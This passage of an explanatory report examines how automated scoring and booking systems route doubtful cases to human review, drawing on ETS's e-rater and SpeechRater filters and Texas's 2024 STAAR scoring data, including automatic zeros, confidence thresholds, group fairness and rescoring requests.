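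That number holds only if there are no errors, which is unrealistic even for a group the system serves well. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, an acceptable group needs 312 of its cases checked to have an 80% chance of passing, which requires a random audit of 31,200 cases.

Individuals are even harder to find. Suppose the clinic gets 10,000 calls a year and audits 400 of them. If someone calls ten times and gets three wrong bookings, there is a 66% chance that the audit includes none of their calls, a 12% chance that it includes at least one of the wrong bookings, and only about a 1 in 200 chance that it includes two. A single wrong booking wouldn't distinguish this person from a typical caller who had bad luck. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes the same point about small groups, where a handful of cases may prove nothing however bad they look.

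The clinic can improve the audit by choosing part of the sample deliberately. Suppose a distance score marks 200 of the 10,000 calls as unusual. The clinic checks all 200 and finds 50 errors, then checks 200 random calls from the other 9,800 and finds 4. Each of those random calls represents 49 calls, so the estimated total is 50 + 4 × 49 = 246 errors, or 2.5% of calls. Treating the 400 checked calls as one random sample would give 13.5%. The audit still takes 400 checks, but it now includes every call the score marked as unusual.

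*ProxyGuard* (2026) notes that collecting 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of the population may require screening about 25,000. A distance score does this screening automatically. To find callers whom the system serves badly but the score misses, the clinic could also select calls with repeats, corrections or hang-ups, and pay people with speech impairments to make test calls.

None of these samples covers every caller, but the clinic can reach them all by texting "Is this the date you wanted?" after each booking. Each reply gives some evidence about that caller, and two "no" answers from one person are a good reason to review that person's earlier calls.

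## How test programmes flag and reroute unusual responses

Organizations that score tests by computer have been sending doubtful answers to human scorers for years, and they send far more of them than any clinic does. People later scored many of the same answers, so the results show how well the filters work. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organization, described two of its systems in 2018, and Texas has published detailed results for the millions of written answers in its spring 2024 reading tests.

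### Three places to stop a response

Yoon and colleagues at ETS divide automated scoring into three stages. The software records the response, measures features of it such as grammar or fluency, and turns those features into a score. An operator can put a filter after each stage.

| Stage | What a filter can look for afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the response | Nothing that the software can score | Silence, a broken microphone, the wrong language, the question copied out |
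| Measuring its features | A failure inside the software, or a response unlike the training data | A grammar parser that returns nothing; a transcript with low confidence |
| Producing the score | A score the model is unsure of | A model that finds several scores about equally likely |

Once a filter has stopped a response, the operator can send it to a person, withhold the score, or give the score with a warning that it is unreliable.

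Yoon and colleagues also distinguish good-faith responses, where the student tried to answer, from bad-faith ones. A student who sits too far from the microphone or misreads the question is still acting in good faith, unlike one who bangs on the keyboard or recites an essay memorized from a website. The same filter can stop both kinds, since a misread question and a memorized essay can each lead to an off-topic response. But a memorized answer often gets through, because it causes no software failure and may raise the score. A filter for unusual responses may therefore stop more honest students with unusual speech or writing than skilled cheats.

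### ETS's filters for essays and speech

ETS used its essay scorer, e-rater, alongside human raters on a high-stakes test of English. A person read each essay first, and only the essays that person could score went on to e-rater. Yoon and colleagues counted the reasons essays were stopped in a sample of over 2 million.

| What stopped the essay | Share of essays | Average final score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
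| The first human reader | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| An automatic check for text that isn't English | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| Too little resemblance to the training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| An unreliable component inside e-rater | 0.06% | 1.09 |

The resemblance filter stopped about 19,000 essays, and their average score was slightly above the middle of the scale. ETS set the filter cautiously, knowing that it would sometimes stop reasonable essays, and sent the stopped essays to another person. If ETS had given them zeros instead, their writers would have lost 2.65 points on average. The table doesn't show what e-rater would have given these essays, so it's unclear how many needed a person to score them.

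SpeechRater, ETS's speech scorer, graded practice tests without human backup. In these tests, people learning English spoke freely for 45 to 60 seconds. To develop a filter for unscorable responses, Yoon and colleagues had experts score 6,000 responses from 1,000 people. The experts marked 10.1% as unscorable, mostly because the recording had failed. The first version of the filter flagged silence and poor audio. The second added a rule to flag responses that the speech recognizer had probably transcribed badly.

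| Filter | Responses flagged | Recall (share of unscorable responses caught) | Precision (share of flagged responses that were unscorable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 9% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| With the rule for recognition errors | 13% | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The fall in precision looks worse than it is because the experts marked responses that a person couldn't score, while the new rule was meant to find responses that the recognizer couldn't transcribe. If the rule flagged a response that the recognizer couldn't transcribe but a person could understand, that counted as a false alarm.

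A better test is to compare SpeechRater's scores with the experts' on responses that people could score. On a scale of 1 to 4, the scores differed by an average of 0.83 points for responses that the second filter flagged and 0.48 for those it let through, so the filter was finding responses that SpeechRater scored badly. It also missed some, as the scores for unflagged responses differed by up to 1.96 points.

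Of the responses that human raters could score, 4.3% were flagged and received no score. Each test taker gave about six responses, so if flags fell at random, about 23% of test takers would have lost at least one score. If flags depended on the speaker's voice, fewer test takers would have been affected, but some would have lost most of their scores. Yoon and colleagues reported figures by response, not by test taker, so their figures don't show which happened.

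The speech recognizer used for these results got 37% of words wrong on a similar test, which was good for learners' unscripted speech at the time. The figures describe ETS's filters in 2018 and don't show how its current tests treat unusual responses.

### How Texas divides the work

Texas began scoring written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) by computer in December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9,690,388 answers to the English-language reading tests for grades 3 to 8 and two high school courses. Each test had two short questions and an essay worth up to 10 points, 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions such as spelling and grammar.

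For each part of an essay, the scoring engine uses one model to predict the first human scorer's mark and another to predict the second's. It then awards the most likely total. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a mark of 1 and 0.4 to a mark of 2, while the other assigns 0.5 to each. Totals of 2, 3 and 4 then have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The engine awards 3, even though that total has a 0.5 probability of being wrong.

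The system decides which answers people should score in four steps.

1. The engine scores every answer and checks it for condition codes, which are labels for unusual answers. Six of the nine codes give the answer a zero immediately, without human review.
2. The system sends about 10% of answers to people at random.
3. It sends answers with any of the other three codes to expert scorers.
4. It sends people the answers in which the engine has the least confidence, those below the 10th percentile.

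When a person scores an answer, that score replaces the engine's. The person doesn't see the engine's score first.

The confidence comes from a probit model, which estimates the probability that the engine's score matches the final human score:

P(match) = Φ(b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …)

The x values describe the pattern of the engine's outputs, and the b values are weights learned from answers that people had also scored. Φ turns the weighted sum into a probability, using the area under a standard bell curve. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 1 gives 84%. For essays, the system makes one such estimate for ideas and one for conventions, puts them on a common scale, adds them and converts the total to a percentile.

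| Route | Short answers | Essays | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To people, at random | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| To people, because of a condition code | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| To people, because of low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Engine alone | 72.2% | 70.8% | 71.8% |

The agency's introduction gives shares of 72.2% for the engine and 28.2% for people, which add up to 100.4%. Based on the counts in its tables, the engine's share is 71.8%. The 72.2% matches the engine's share for short answers alone.

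More than 10% of answers were flagged for low confidence because the agency used two versions of the engine. Each version flagged about 10% of answers, and the two sets only partly overlapped. The first version was trained on earlier tests. A few days after testing ended, the agency retrained the engine on some of the new answers and rescored every answer.

### Did low confidence find the right answers?

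The random sample shows how well the engine scores ordinary answers, which gives a baseline for the low-confidence ones. The table gives the average share of short answers that received exactly the same score.

| Sample | Two human scorers | Engine and final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The engine's apparent lead over people in the random sample is slightly overstated. The human figure compares two scorers with each other, while the engine's figure compares it with the final score, which an expert decided when two scorers disagreed.

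The confidence model found answers that the engine scored less reliably. On those answers, the engine's agreement was about 15 percentage points lower than in the random sample, and the human scorers' agreement was 6 points lower. Some answers were hard for people as well as the engine to score. On low-confidence essays in the second high school course, two people gave the same mark for conventions only 48% of the time, compared with 68% in the random sample.

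The agency doesn't report what share of the engine's disagreements with people this routing caught, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Out of every 1,000 short answers, about 163 went to people because the engine's confidence was low, and about 705 kept the engine's ordinary score. The rest were in the random sample or had a condition code. If the engine disagreed with people on 12.9% of these 868 answers, as it did in the random sample, there were about 112 disagreements. About 45 of them, or 40%, were among the low-confidence answers. Choosing 163 of the 868 at random would have caught about 19%. The other 67 or so were among the 705 answers the engine scored alone, nearly one in ten of those answers. Not all of these disagreements are engine errors, since people disagree with each other even more often.

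The percentile threshold probably wastes some of the human scorers' time. The engine matched people on 95.1% of its least confident answers to a one-point writing question in the first high school course, but on only 72.4% of a random sample of answers to a two-point reading question in grade 4. For both questions, the system sent people at least the least confident tenth of answers. It could instead rank the answers to all the questions by their estimated probability of a match and send people the lowest. People would score the same number of answers, but more of those answers would come from questions where the engine matches people less often.

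A threshold can also be based on few examples. For the essay in the second high school course, the agency set the retrained model's percentiles using 376 essays, so only about 38 fell below the threshold.

### Zeros without a human reader

About 10% of the essays, or 320,000, received a zero without any human review.

| Reason for the zero | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| Eight words or fewer | 4.7% |
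| At least 80% copied from the passage, question or directions | 3.9% |
| Only a refusal such as "I don't know", or no letters or numbers | 1.1% |
| Blank | 0.2% |
| More than 30 characters, mainly in Spanish | 0.1% |
| Mostly the same text repeated | 0.0% |

Third graders were affected most. About 16% of their essays got an automatic zero, and 9.6% were too short. Short answers could also get an automatic zero, but only about 2% did.

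Most of these zeros are probably right under the state's rules, since human scorers also have codes for blank answers, refusals, insufficient answers, answers with no original writing and answers in another language. But the agency seems to have left the automatic zeros out of its random check. The sample was the smallest share of all essays in the grades with the most automatic zeros, as would be expected if the agency drew 10% of only the remaining essays. In grade 3, 84% of essays remained and the sample was 8.5% of the total. In grade 5, 93% remained and the sample was 9.3%.

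Checking a tenth of the automatic zeros would require people to score about 32,000 more essays, roughly 3% more than the 942,102 they already scored. The check would show, for example, how often the language detector mistakes English for Spanish, or how often a very short essay deserves a point.

Even a correct zero may not show why the student failed. A third grader who has trouble using a keyboard may type only eight words and, under this rule, get the same score as a student who didn't try. The first student may need another way to answer, such as dictation.

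Students who answer in Spanish present a similar problem. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), people score all answers on the Spanish versions of the tests. A January bulletin from the Texas Education Agency (2026) indicates that Spanish reading tests exist for grades 3 to 5. A student who answers an English test in Spanish has shown that they can write, but not that they can write in English. The zero may be a fair measure of English, but it would be more useful if the school also saw the code, because the student may need help with English or a different test.

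The agency's 2023 explanation also gives the wrong impression of what happens to these answers. It states that answers with condition codes go to trained human scorers, and its examples of these codes include blank answers, answers with too few words and answers in another language. But in spring 2024, six of the nine codes did not lead to human review.

The other three codes worked very differently from one another. One flags answers with many words that don't appear in the engine's training sample. People gave 97% to 100% of these answers a zero, depending on the question, and the Texas Education Agency is considering no longer sending them to people. About 65,000 answers had this code, so even with a 1% error rate, hundreds of students would lose points. About 3% of the grade 3 essays with this code earned at least one point for ideas. Some of those children may have misspelled words that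 do appear in the sample.

ETS's resemblance filter also checked for unusual vocabulary, but the essays it stopped were much better than those stopped in Texas. One likely reason is that a person had already removed the gibberish before ETS's filter ran, whereas in Texas the gibberish reached the filter. Operators therefore need to check what a flag picks out on their own test before copying another test's rule for flagged answers.

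Nearly 30,000 essays received the "unusual scores" code, which marks very short essays that the engine scored above the minimum and essays on which its two models' scores differed by more than a point. In grade 6, people gave 48% of these essays no points for ideas and 14% 5 or 6 points out of 6, so automatic zeros would have been badly wrong for some.

The third code, for answers that resemble ones people had coded, was rarely used. The agency's new training sample contained too few examples to build a model for most questions.

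### Results for groups of students

The agency compared the engine's scores with human scores separately for girls; boys; Black, Latino and white students; students from low-income families; and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. The table gives average results for the ideas score on essays in the random sample.

| Group | Same score from engine and people | Weighted kappa | Engine's average minus people's (standard deviations) |
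|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Latino | 55.0% | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Low-income | 56.2% | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Black | 56.8% | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Emergent bilingual | 57.3% | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The engine gave emergent bilingual students' essays very slightly higher scores than people did, so these figures show no sign that it marks them down. Exact agreement is also higher for these students than for white students, probably because a larger share of their essays score low, and low-scoring essays are easier to agree on. Weighted kappa, which accounts for the spread of scores, is the same for both groups.

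One of the eight two-point short-answer questions missed the agency's target for boys and emergent bilingual students. On that question, the engine matched the final score for 77.8% of emergent bilingual students' answers, while two people matched each other on 83.6%. The gap of 5.8 percentage points was slightly over the limit of 5.25.

The fairness comparison leaves out every answer with a condition code, so it doesn't cover the automatic zeros. Emergent bilingual students probably had a larger share of their essays left out this way than other students did. The random samples contained 76,898 two-point short answers from emergent bilingual students but only 65,831 essays, or 14% fewer. For all other students, the difference was 8%. Each student was supposed to answer both kinds of question, and codes were much more common on essays.

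The agency also gives no results for students with disabilities. A bill in the Texas Legislature (2025) would address part of this problem. It would allow machine scoring if the training data include answers from low-income students, emergent bilingual students or students eligible for special education, and if an independent body has evaluated the method. Cambium Assessment, which built the engine, carried out the 2024 analysis.

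The system also doesn't identify individual students whom the engine scores badly. Each student wrote three answers, and the system routed each one separately. A student whose answers all had low confidence would get three human scores, but nothing in the procedure would prompt anyone to ask why.

### Requests for a second score

Schools and parents can also question a score. The district can then have a person score the answer again for a fee, which the agency waives if the score changes.

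*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reported 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The director of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributed the growth to superintendents and the media publicizing the process. After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about twice as many as the year before.

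A higher second score is weak evidence that the first score was wrong. Suppose an essay deserves 5 points, and any scorer gives it 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If a district requested a second score for every such essay, 31% of the scores would rise and 31% would fall. If it requested one only for the essays that got 4, 75% would rise and none would fall. The first scorers would then seem harsh, even though the second scorers were no more accurate.

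Districts have good reason to contest the most promising cases, since they pay only when the score stays the same. The figures fit this explanation. From 2025 to 2026, the number of requests tripled while the number of raised scores doubled. If each request covers one score, the success rate fell from about 31% to about 21%. It may have fallen because districts that had first contested only their most promising cases began to contest weaker ones.

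*STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests. This isn't the scoring engine's error rate, because nobody requested a second score for most answers. Students benefit from rescoring only if their district knows about it and is willing to risk the fee.

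Selection also complicates the comparison between people and the engine. Of the scores that the state raised in 2026, people had originally given 42% and the engine 58%. If the division of work was similar to 2024, people scored only about 28% of answers, so their scores were raised disproportionately often. This doesn't show that people are worse scorers, because the system sends them the difficult answers, on which a second person is more likely to disagree. Districts may also contest human and machine scores at different rates.

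The same problem affected the first test with the engine, in December 2023, when many more students than usual got zeros for their writing. The Texas Education Agency pointed out that many of those students were retaking the test. The Texas Tribune (2024) confirms that most students who take it in December do so after a low score, but mentions an exception in the Lewisville district, where high school students on an altered schedule take the test for the first time in December. Comparing the zeros in such districts with those from earlier years would help separate the effect of the engine from the effect of who took the test. The agency later offered districts more information about some of that December's essays.

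*11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reported another correction in 2026, in which about 27,200 students gained credit after experts rescored questions that ask for a number, word or phrase. The agency said that the engine had not scored any of these questions, so the correction is not evidence about the engine. It came from the state's annual review of scores, which covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the results of 1.7%, whether or not anyone had complained.

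### Automatic rescoring near a boundary

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has rescored essays without waiting for a request when a student's total on the reading test is within one point of the next performance level. One point can change the result for these students, so rescoring matters more for them than for most others. The rule works like a stakes-based threshold, except that it uses the distance to the boundary instead of how serious an error would be.

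The rule also removes the need for someone to notice the problem and pay a fee. But it covers students just below a boundary, not those just above it. If the second scores are as variable as the first, some students will move up a level and none will move down, even if the scoring is no more accurate overall. A rise in the number of students reaching a level after rescoring is therefore not evidence that the engine had been too harsh.

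The rule will usually miss the largest errors. If the engine wrongly gives a zero to an essay that deserves 6 points, the student's total is 6 points too low. Unless that total falls just below another boundary, the agency will rescore the essay only if the student's district asks.

Better evidence should already exist, because the system sends a random sample of answers to human scorers every year. But as of July 2026, the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page listed reports on automated scoring for spring 2023 and spring 2024, and none for 2025 or 2026, when requests grew most. Results from those two years' samples would show whether the engine had become less accurate or districts had begun to ask more often.
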